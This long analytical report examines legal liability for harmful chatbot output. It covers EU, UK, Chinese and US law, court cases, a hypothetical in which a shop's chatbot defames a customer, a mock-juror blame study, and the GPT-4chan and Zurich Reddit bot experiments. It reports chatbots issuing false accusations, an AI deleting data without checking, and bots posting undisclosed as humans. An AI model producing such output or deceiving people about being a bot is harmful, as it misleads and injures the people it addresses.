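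A Berlin court took a different view on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling. A company from a perfume group had complained that AI-generated answers about imitation perfumes infringed trademark and competition law, but the court rejected its claims (LG Berlin II, 2026). According to Grünecker, the court found that users understand such answers as summaries of other people's websites and that the search company only supplies the technical framework.

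The two results are compatible because the claims were different. The perfume company had to show that the summaries were the search engine's own commercial communication, while the publishers had to show that Google had made a false statement about them. But the courts disagree about how ordinary people read an AI summary, and a higher court will have to settle that.

Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and cites an EU code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, which doesn't treat developers as having written everything their models produce. This is a weak argument about liability, because there is no reason for a labelling code to specify whom an injured person can sue.

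In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno (2026) sees the German courts converging on liability and adds two more decisions. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could be unlawful under competition law, but dismissed the claim because the overview wasn't false. In May 2026, an appeal court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno doesn't discuss Berlin, so "convergence" slightly overstates how far the courts agree. The Hamm case is still the most likely to lead to a ruling that lower courts across Germany would follow.

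### The AI Act and the summary of training data

None of these cases depended on the EU's AI Act. The Munich judges held that all it adds to injured people's rights under national law is a right to complain to a regulator. The Act regulates companies before anyone is harmed, mainly by making them document and test their systems.

Large language models fall under its rules for general-purpose AI models. The main duties apply to the "provider", a term that covers both the company that develops a model and one that has it developed and releases it under its own name. As Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, point out, this combines two roles that different companies may play. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new models have had to:

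- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The summary requirement is the rule most relevant to toxic web text. In the Commission's template, providers name the large public datasets they used, give the period in which their crawlers collected pages, and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken from them. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Providers also describe how they removed illegal content.

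A reader can therefore find out whether a forum was among a model's largest sources, which outsiders previously had to guess. But the provider doesn't have to say how much of the text was toxic, where it set a filter's threshold or what share of documents the filter removed. The requirement on illegal content doesn't cover lawful abuse, so a company could comply without mentioning how it handles slurs. Such a summary can reveal little. OpenAI, for example, describes the text behind GPT-6 Astra as filtered "for quality and safety".

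The Act places further duties on providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate, a conventional model with 100 billion parameters passes that point after training on about 17 trillion tokens. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's preamble gives illegal, false or discriminatory content as one example of a systemic risk. The code of practice that most leading developers signed in 2025 concentrates on other risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

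Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A provider could break these rules by failing to document or test its model, but a single racist answer wouldn't by itself be a violation.

### Does the Digital Services Act cover chatbots?

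The Digital Services Act (DSA) was written for companies that carry, store or find other people's content. A hosting service, such as a social network, isn't liable for a user's illegal post if it doesn't know about the post. But it must let people report illegal content, and it must deal with the reports. Other EU and national laws determine what is illegal, so the same post may be illegal in Germany and lawful in Denmark.

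X fits this description easily, but a standalone chatbot does not. Hosting means storing information that a user provided, whereas a chatbot generates new text. The Munich court denied Google the hosting exemption for this reason. But if a chatbot isn't a hosting service, the duty to handle reports of illegal content may not apply to it either, which is a drawback for people who want chatbots to be accountable.

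A chatbot that searches the web could instead count as a search engine. The DSA's definition covers services that search, in principle, all websites and return results "in any format", which seems wide enough to include a written answer. The Commission can designate a search engine as "very large" once it has 45 million monthly EU users. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function in 2025, and the Commission was considering designation at the end of that year. Designated services must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, and can face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

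Google Search, which includes AI Overviews, already has this status. Because the DSA's duties and its exemptions from liability are separate rules, regulators can treat AI Overviews as part of a search engine when they examine its risks, and a court can still treat them as Google's own statements when someone sues.

The Act applies most clearly when a chatbot is built into a large platform. X is a very large platform, so it has to consider the effects Grok's posts might have there, regardless of who counts as their author.

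### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to claim compensation for some harm caused by AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive it replaces left doubt about whether software was a product. The new one expressly includes software and AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

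Claimants must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. This could help a family that can't examine how a chatbot was trained.

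The kinds of damage are limited, however. The directive covers:

- death and physical injury;
- medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

It doesn't cover purely financial losses, invasions of privacy, discrimination or damage to reputation. Only individuals can claim, so the Munich publishers couldn't have used it. Someone whom a chatbot called a racial slur would have no claim for the insult alone, but a user who developed diagnosed depression after months of abuse from a companion chatbot might have one.

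Even then, the company could argue that the harm came from information and not from a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bad advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed printed advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The new directive's preamble also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book.

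A chatbot is harder to classify because the directive covers software, and here the software writes the words. A claim about missing age checks or a broken crisis procedure looks like a product claim, while a claim about a single cruel sentence looks more like the horseradish case. The judge in *Garcia* made much the same distinction in Florida.

A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of the remaining harms. If someone who had to prove fault under national law showed that a company had broken certain duties of care, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims over insults and damaged reputations therefore still depend on each country's own law, as the German cases do.

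Individuals can also use data protection law, which the Munich publishers couldn't because they are companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to correct inaccurate information about them. In March 2025, the campaign group noyb filed a complaint under it on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. Sadeddine and colleagues note that people still debate whether a model contains personal data in the legal sense. If it does, correcting an error might require changing the model as well as blocking the answer.

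### The UK Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers some chatbots, depending on what they can do. It applies to services where users can encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. According to Ofcom, the regulator, this includes sites where people share chatbots they have made, and chatbots that search several websites or databases for answers. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography is not covered.

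Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends little on how dangerous the chatbot is. The Act could cover an assistant that looks up train times on several websites but not a companion chatbot that insults a lonely teenager.

Services within the Act must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. The relevant offences include threats, harassment and stirring up hatred. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some lawful material, including abuse and incitement to hatred based on race, religion, sex, disability and similar characteristics. Services have no general duty to remove lawful abuse for adult users. Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

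When a service judges whether a bot's post is illegal, the Act requires it to consider the state of mind of the person who presumably controls the bot. This rule works well for a spammer who runs a thousand fake accounts but less well for Grok, because xAI's engineers control the system without choosing its sentences.

Under the Act, a bot can count as a user of a platform only if the platform's owner doesn't control it. Grok's developer, xAI, belongs to the same group as X, so X could argue that Grok's posts aren't users' content, although a post that a user prompted may still qualify. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexual images made with Grok, but it acknowledged that the Act's treatment of chatbots limited what it could do about the standalone Grok service.

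In February 2026, the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers require chatbots outside the Online Safety Act to protect users from illegal content. The power would not affect companies until ministers used it to make detailed rules. Because it would cover only illegal content, it would not apply to an ordinary insult to an adult.

### China's limits on training text and output

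China's rules apply from the selection of web pages for training to the model's output. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They ban content that promotes ethnic hatred, discrimination, violence or obscenity, and require respect for people's reputation. They also ban political content such as calls to overthrow the state, and require output to uphold "core socialist values".

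The measures also give a company that provides a generative AI service the responsibility of a producer of online content. This settles by statute the question that divides the German courts. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the problem (for example, by further training), and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

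A technical document from February 2024 turned these duties into numbers, and a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 builds on it. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to show that a service is ready for approval. The main limits are:

| What the company checks | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Each source of training text | Do not use it if more than 5% is illegal or harmful |
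| At least 4,000 training items, checked by people | At least 96% acceptable |
| At least 10% of the training text, checked by software | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | At most 5% refused |

The 5% limit is less strict than it sounds. If Chinese inspectors used the same definition of toxicity as Mendu and colleagues, Common Crawl, FineWeb and C4 would all pass as sources, with 2.1% to 4.1% toxic pages. All three would fail the software check, though C4 only narrowly, so a developer would still have to filter them. However, the definitions differ a great deal, because the Chinese one includes political material that Mendu and colleagues would have had no reason to count as toxic.

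The limit applies to each source separately, so a forum where 6% of posts are abusive can't be used as it stands, even if a filter could easily find those posts. A huge website where 4% of pages are abusive can still be used, though it might contribute far more abuse in total. Western experiments on filtering don't clearly support any particular threshold.

The limit on refusals is more unusual, since none of the EU or British rules described here sets a comparable figure. A model that refuses every sensitive question fails the standard, because it must also answer at least 95% of the harmless ones. But the company chooses many of the test questions itself, so the result depends on how difficult it makes them.

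A company can be responsible to the regulator without owing users compensation. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a man's claim over false information that a chatbot had given him about a university. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so he had to prove that the company was at fault. It found no fault because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy, much as OpenAI had in *Walters*.

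## How is responsibility divided among developer, deployer and user?

Courts have decided only a few cases about company chatbots, and in those they held the deployer responsible for the output. A developer may share responsibility for a fault that the deployer couldn't have found or fixed, and a user can become responsible by provoking the output or publishing it. A contract between the developer and deployer can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it doesn't stop a third party who was harmed from suing either one.

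### A shop's chatbot calls a customer a thief

Suppose an online shoe shop licenses a language model from a large developer. The shop fine-tunes it on old customer service chats, writes a system prompt asking for playful answers, and puts the chatbot in a public help channel. When a customer, Ana, asks about a late refund, the chatbot calls her a pathetic liar and falsely claims that the shop has caught her stealing before. Another customer, Ben, posts a screenshot on social media, where 50,000 people see it.

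In the United States, the accusation could support a legal claim if Ana can prove fault and harm, but the insult alone rarely would. The table shows what each party controlled, probably knew and could have done.

| | Developer | Shop | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Pretraining text, safety training, documentation | Fine-tuning data, system prompt, moderation, the public channel | The screenshot and its caption |
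| Probably knew | That models sometimes produce abuse and false accusations | Its own test results and any earlier complaints | What the chatbot had written, but not whether it was true |
| Could have done | Warned that fine-tuning can weaken safety training | Tested the fine-tuned model, blocked claims about crimes, kept replies private | Hidden Ana's name or not posted |

Hilbert similarly divides a system's history into five layers: the training objective, training, deployment, the user's prompt, and oversight after release. People make deliberate choices at every layer, and Hilbert proposes grading their responsibility by how specific those choices were and how foreseeable the harm was. By that standard, the shop's decision to publish unchecked answers about named customers probably carries more responsibility than the developer's decision to train a model on next-token prediction. But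 the proposal doesn't divide responsibility into percentages, and Hilbert lists "who owes what share" as a gap in existing law.

### Rulings against deployers

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. After losing a grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about its discount for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline didn't accept claims after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

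Air Canada denied that it was liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission", PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't.

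The decision is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level and rather superficial, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, points out that the tribunal said little about why the airline was negligent. The conversation took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have used prewritten answers rather than a language model. Moffatt also lost money by acting on false information, whereas Ana hasn't acted on the accusation against her and so would need a different kind of claim.

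The German appeal court in Hamm dealt with the question more fully in its ruling of 12 May 2026. Two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run the beauty treatment company Aesthetify. Its chatbot described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, although neither had completed specialist training. It also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the company and has published the judgment.

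Aesthetify used several defences that Ana's shop might also try. It said an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on texts from Aesthetify's website, which contained no false claims about the doctors' training. It said the software worked autonomously and nobody could tell what had caused the answers. It also argued that customers know AI makes mistakes.

The court found against Aesthetify on every claim. It described the chatbot as a technical tool that the company used to communicate with customers. After the association complained, Aesthetify had instructed the chatbot to answer questions about specialist titles neutrally and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The false answers stopped, and the court took this as proof that the company had enough control over the chatbot.

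That inference is fair for Aesthetify, since a clinic can easily predict questions about its doctors' qualifications. It would be weaker for the shoe shop. The shop can easily filter out one word after a complaint, but it can't list in advance every false accusation its chatbot might make. It could still block all statements about customers' criminal records, which its chatbot has no need to discuss.

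The Canadian tribunal required negligence, even if it explained its finding poorly, and the German court, in Hamm, only ordered Aesthetify to stop and to repay €260 in costs. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) therefore reads too much into the two decisions when it suggests a possible trend towards holding companies strictly liable, in effect, for what their website chatbots tell customers. The Hamm judgment also wasn't final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the Federal Court of Justice doesn't appear to have ruled on it since.

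DLA Piper found no similar US decision as of June. In a US court, Ana's best evidence of carelessness would probably be that the shop never tested the model after fine-tuning.

### The developer's share

The developer didn't write the system prompt and probably never saw Ana's conversation. The case against the developer is strongest if the model had a fault that the shop couldn't reasonably have discovered. Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the model often accused people of crimes when they asked for refunds, and the developer left this out of the documentation. The shop would then have had no reason to add a safeguard. The omission could breach the EU's AI Act and, in the United States, could support a negligence claim.

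It is less clear whether a developer can be liable for a deployer's conduct under agency law, which makes one party answer for another that acts on its behalf. Hilbert thinks that agency law works well for deployers but may not reach the company that trained the model. The main example is *Mobley v. Workday*, where a 2024 ruling only let a case against a supplier of hiring software continue, though Hilbert describes it as holding a deployer liable. The judge accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent because they had allegedly handed over to it the task of rejecting applicants. The same argument would be harder to make against a developer that licenses a general model to thousands of shops, because it is further removed from each of them.

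Fine-tuning complicates the division of responsibility because even harmless training data can make an assistant more toxic, as Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell found. In Ana's case, the developer could say that the shop had damaged the model's safety training. The shop could reply that the developer offered fine-tuning as a service and didn't warn customers about a known risk. They could test whether fine-tuning caused the problem by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same refund requests several hundred times. If only the fine-tuned model accused customers of theft, the shop would probably deserve most of the blame, unless the developer had kept quiet about the risk.

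Fine-tuning doesn't usually make the shop the model's developer legally. As a rough test, European Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the shop trained on 10,000 chats of 500 tokens each, it used 5 million tokens, about a three-millionth of a pretraining run of 15 trillion. The shop would be far below the threshold even if its fine-tuning had undone much of the safety training.

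The developer has less control if it releases open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's internal numbers and run it. The developer can't monitor the shop's use, close its account or make it install a safer version. The shop can remove any safeguard, so it takes on more of the responsibility. The developer still decides what to release, and it has reason to test more carefully beforehand because it can't withdraw the model later.

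The AI Act nevertheless exempts these developers from giving regulators and downstream companies the technical documentation that other developers must provide, as long as the model is free and open-source and doesn't pose a systemic risk. The shop may therefore have to find out more about the model on its own.

### When a user prompts or publishes the output

Ben didn't write the accusation, but he showed it to far more people than had seen it in the help channel. Traditionally, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is as liable as the person who made it, and English law still largely follows that rule.

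Ben has more protection under US law, because Section 230 covers users as well as companies. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article in online newsgroups. Ben could argue that the accusation came from another content provider, either the shop or the developer. He may therefore have a defence that the shop and the developer lack, although no court appears to have applied Section 230 to a screenshot of a chatbot's answer.

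Section 230 wouldn't cover anything Ben added himself, such as a claim that he had seen Ana steal. Captioning the screenshot "Shoplifter caught" would present the accusation as true, while "Look what this broken chatbot told a customer" would give readers reason to doubt it.

Now suppose that Ben caused the output. He tells the chatbot to play a security guard who accuses Ana of theft, then crops his request out of the screenshot. Most of the fault is his, because he chose the victim and the accusation, knew it was false and hid his part in it. The shop might still bear some of the fault if a simple request was enough, because it should expect customers to try such things. It would bear less if Ben had needed hours of attempts to get past several safeguards. Records of the conversation would show which happened.

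The shop may also have to pay for harm caused by Ben's post. In US defamation law, the original publisher can be liable for repetition it had reason to expect, and people often share strange chatbot answers.

### California and Colorado

Under a California law that has applied since January 2026, defendants may not argue that AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), was enacted in October 2025. It covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant, so it could apply to the developer, the shop and a user like Ben. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

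The shop therefore couldn't argue in a California court that the chatbot had acted on its own. But it could argue that it had no reason to expect an accusation of theft, which is often much the same argument. It could also blame the developer, since AB 316 allows evidence about another company's fault.

Ana would still have to prove her claim, because AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. California already held people responsible for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* explains. Labour unions supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it.

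Colorado has gone further and told courts how to divide fault between developers and deployers, but only in a narrow class of cases. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave that starting date in late November. The rule covers discrimination claims over decisions in which an automated system played a real part, if they concern education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. In these cases:

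- The court divides fault according to each company's relative fault for the violation.
- The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.
- The section doesn't create joint and several liability, under which one defendant may have to pay for all of them, but it leaves existing rules on this in place.
- The developer and deployer generally can't use a contract to make each other pay for their own discrimination, though they can buy insurance.

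Ana's claim falls outside the rule because it concerns defamation by a shoe shop. The rule could apply if the shop used the same model to score job applicants and Ana received a lower score because of her ethnic origin.

Under Colorado's own test, a company that alters a system becomes its developer only if the change affects what the system is for. Fine-tuning that made the system more abusive but kept its purpose the same wouldn't meet this test, though it could matter much more to users than a change of purpose.

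Congress could still change the law nationally. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The senators were mainly concerned about cyberattacks, not abusive text.

### What contracts and insurance can shift

Within limits such as Colorado's, the shop and the developer can divide the cost between themselves as they like. They would typically do so through four kinds of clause:

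- A usage policy bans uses such as harassment and may require the shop to test its product. If the shop breaks the policy, the developer can close its account and use the breach against it in a dispute.
- An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Developers often require business customers to cover claims that arise from their use of a model. The indemnities that developers offer in return have mostly covered copyright claims.
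- A liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other, often to a year's fees.
- A disclaimer states that output may be wrong or offensive and that the developer doesn't guarantee it.

A contract's cap on the developer's liability can matter more than how fault is divided. Suppose Ana recovers $100,000 from the shop, and the developer was 40% to blame. If the shop's contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at the $6,000 the shop paid in fees last year, the shop can recover at most $6,000 of the developer's $40,000 share.

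*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the division between developer and deployer as mainly a matter for contracts, because both are probably corporations that can negotiate. A bank deploying a model may be able to do so, but a small shop usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, so the division may reflect bargaining power more than fault.

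Ana never signed the contract between the two companies, so it can't take away her right to sue the developer. If she wins, the developer can ask the shop to honour its indemnity, but a bankrupt shop won't be able to pay. The shop's terms might bind Ana as a customer, although many countries restrict terms that take away consumers' rights. If the chatbot falsely accused someone who had never used the shop, those terms couldn't bind that person.

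A disclaimer can still weaken an outsider's claim by changing how readers understand the output, as in *Walters*, though LG München I gave a similar argument little weight.

Insurance may not cover the loss either. Standard US business liability policies cover "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One version removes only this part of the cover, so a shop with that exclusion could still be insured for a customer's physical injury but not for Ana's claim. Insurers choose whether to add the exclusions, so the shop would have to check its policy.

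Some insurers sell separate cover for AI errors. One product, which the start-up Armilla launched through Lloyd's of London in 2025, pays when a system performs worse than it did at the initial assessment. It might not pay for a rare false accusation by a chatbot whose performance had not declined.

### Who pays a $100,000 loss

Suppose a jury values Ana's loss at $100,000 and finds the shop 50% at fault, the developer 20% and Ben 30%. Under proportionate liability, each owes only that share. Under joint and several liability, Ana can collect the full amount from any one of them, who can then try to recover the others' shares. The table shows how much Ana receives.

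| Who can pay | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer and Ben | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer only | $20,000 | $100,000 |

The choice between these rules decides who bears the loss when a defendant has no money. Under proportionate liability, Ana bears it even though she did nothing wrong. Joint and several liability can shift it to a company that was only slightly at fault. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the victim and one defendant are each 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss, and that defendant may have to pay $99,000.

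Many US states use a mixture. Some impose joint and several liability only on a defendant with more than half of the fault, so the shop, at exactly 50%, would not be jointly liable. In California, defendants in negligence cases are jointly liable for economic losses but pay only their own share of other harm, including distress and damage to reputation. If $40,000 of Ana's loss were lost income and $60,000 were distress, the developer could owe $40,000 plus 20% of $60,000, or $52,000.

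The claimant's own fault can also reduce the payment. In most states, a claimant who is 10% at fault for a $100,000 loss receives $90,000. Many states award nothing once the claimant's share reaches 50% or 51%, and a few award nothing if the claimant is at fault at all. These rules developed mainly for negligence, so a court might apply them differently to defamation. It could also treat the harm from Ben's post as separate from the harm in the help channel.

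A chatbot has no separate share of fault in these calculations. If courts treated it like an employee, any fault assigned to it would count toward the deployer's share. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45%. The total, 64%, exceeded the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

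No US court has adopted that approach for chatbots as a general rule, so jurors may have to decide who is to blame. Nguyen and colleagues tested how 199 Americans would do this in a study published in November 2026. Each participant read two of four cases in which generative AI had contributed to an accident or loss, then divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

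Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the blame at least once. One participant gave it 65% of the blame because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Participants blamed the AI more often when the deployer had helped to cause the harm (40% and 37% of answers in the two cases) than when it hadn't (16% and 10%).

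When participants could no longer assign responsibility to the AI, its share often went to someone other than the deployer. The next table shows one participant's answers and two ways the AI's 15% could have moved.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer took the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three shares grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
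| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

To get the proportional figures, the researchers divided each person's first share by the 85% that hadn't been assigned to the AI. If the loss were $100,000, this participant's second answer would reduce the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000 in most states. Under proportionate liability, the deployer would pay only $30,000 of that.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim or user received blame that would otherwise have gone to the deployer. But this figure includes participants who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Compared with proportional scaling, blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%), which is better evidence that people had changed their view of who was responsible.

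The study's four cases concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data, not toxic speech, and the researchers wrote all four so that the victim was partly at fault. Ana only asked about a refund, so jurors would have less reason to blame her, though they might well blame Ben. The study also treated developer and deployer as one company, so it can't show how jurors would divide fault between them. And the participants answered alone, on a form that let them blame the AI system, while real jurors discuss the case together and don't get that option.

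Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would protect a victim when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay. It wouldn't help when they shift blame only to the victim, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers.

One objection is that jurors might assign a little undeserved fault to a rich company so that the victim gets paid. To test this, the researchers explained various liability rules and showed participants what their percentages of fault meant in dollars. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. For joint and several liability, the estimated effect was close to zero, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so a modest effect is still possible.

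Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proposal could be expensive for small companies. If a jury found the shoe shop 5% at fault for a prank by a user with no money, the shop could have to pay the whole $100,000.

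## What do professional ethics require of builders, deployers and users?

Codes of professional ethics require more than the law does. They cover abuse that is legal, give builders a duty to disclose known problems, and protect workers as well as customers. But the societies that publish the computing codes can discipline only their members, and an expelled member can still release models. Lawyers who use chatbots risk heavier penalties, because a court can fine or suspend them for passing on false output.

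### The GPT-4chan experiment

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to run a bot on /pol/ without revealing that it was a program, and later added nine more. Mellor (2022) reports in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that the ten bots posted about 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods.

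Users noticed the flood of posts, and some suspected a government agent or a team. Blank posts eventually exposed the bots. People on /pol/ often post a picture without text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but couldn't attach a picture. After Kilcher removed the bots, users kept accusing each other of being bots.

On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the project and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student, tried it on four harmless tweets. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. In her thread *Decision to Post*, Cramer guessed from these trials that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. Four trials are far too few to support that number, but Kilcher also called the model "quite vile".

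### Kilcher's defence

Kilcher told Vice in *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022) that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He argued that posts in the board's usual style couldn't have hurt anyone there, and he asked his critics for one concrete example of harm. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, replied that the harm was foreseeable. People can call an act foolish because of the harm it is likely to cause, without waiting for that harm to occur. Kilcher's demand was almost impossible to meet, since outsiders had no way to link an anonymous reader's later behaviour to a particular post.

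He also pointed out that people could already produce abuse with other free models, and that he hadn't released the code for the bots. Andrey Kurenkov, writing in The Gradient (2022), answered that Kilcher had still done much of the work for anyone who wanted a hate speech bot. Both are partly right, because a skilled programmer could have rebuilt GPT-4chan from public materials, but many of the people who downloaded it probably couldn't.

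Kilcher argued that GPT-4chan had research value because it beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov notes that both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part. GPT-4chan may have scored higher only because it had lost some knowledge of popular myths and answered more randomly. The result is better evidence of a flaw in the test than of a truthful model, and Kilcher himself told Vice that his results had exposed weaknesses in benchmarks.

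The objection about consent is harder to answer. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, argued that Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge, on a forum with many teenage users, and that no ethics board would have allowed it. Ethics boards mostly oversee universities and funded research, so he probably didn't need their permission. But Kurenkov found messages showing that Kilcher had at first planned to write a paper on the experiment. Kilcher also recorded the bots' exchanges with users and offered the data to researchers. He was collecting data on people much as a researcher would, but without the usual protections for them.

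### The condemnation and Hugging Face's response

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan as "a clear example of irresponsible practice" (quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*). By 5 July, 360 people had signed it. The signatories accepted that someone could have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but they objected to the deceptive posting. Dustin Tran of Google Brain also opposed unrestricted deployment, but thought a mass letter against one independent researcher was excessive.

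Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain in *Moderating model marketplaces* that Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the posting experiment but at first kept the model available, with warnings and without the tool for trying it online. The company then rushed out a feature that restricted access, and soon blocked downloads completely. In *Conditions for availability*, a thread opened by ykilcher, a staff member explained that no licence or access check could ensure people used the model only for research. He also acknowledged that Kilcher had contacted the company weeks earlier, and that it should have asked him to wait. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and copies were available elsewhere.

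The case settled little about whether such models should be released. Hugging Face has since hosted other models trained on 4chan posts, including two in v2ray's *GPT4chan Series Release*, which leave out /pol/ and carry a research-only disclaimer. The developers of *Assistant Pepe 70B*, a 2026 model, even present 4chan data as a likely reason for its good test results. Gorwa and Veale describe release decisions as difficult because a model can contain harmful content but is also a tool that can help researchers detect abuse or help a harasser write it. There was more agreement about disclosure. Even people who valued the model for research, such as Delangue, thought letting it post on 4chan was wrong.

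### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Three years later, researchers at the University of Zurich did something similar with polite comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments there without telling users, according to The Decoder. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

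| | GPT-4chan | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | None | University committee approved it |
| Check before posting | None | A researcher read each comment |
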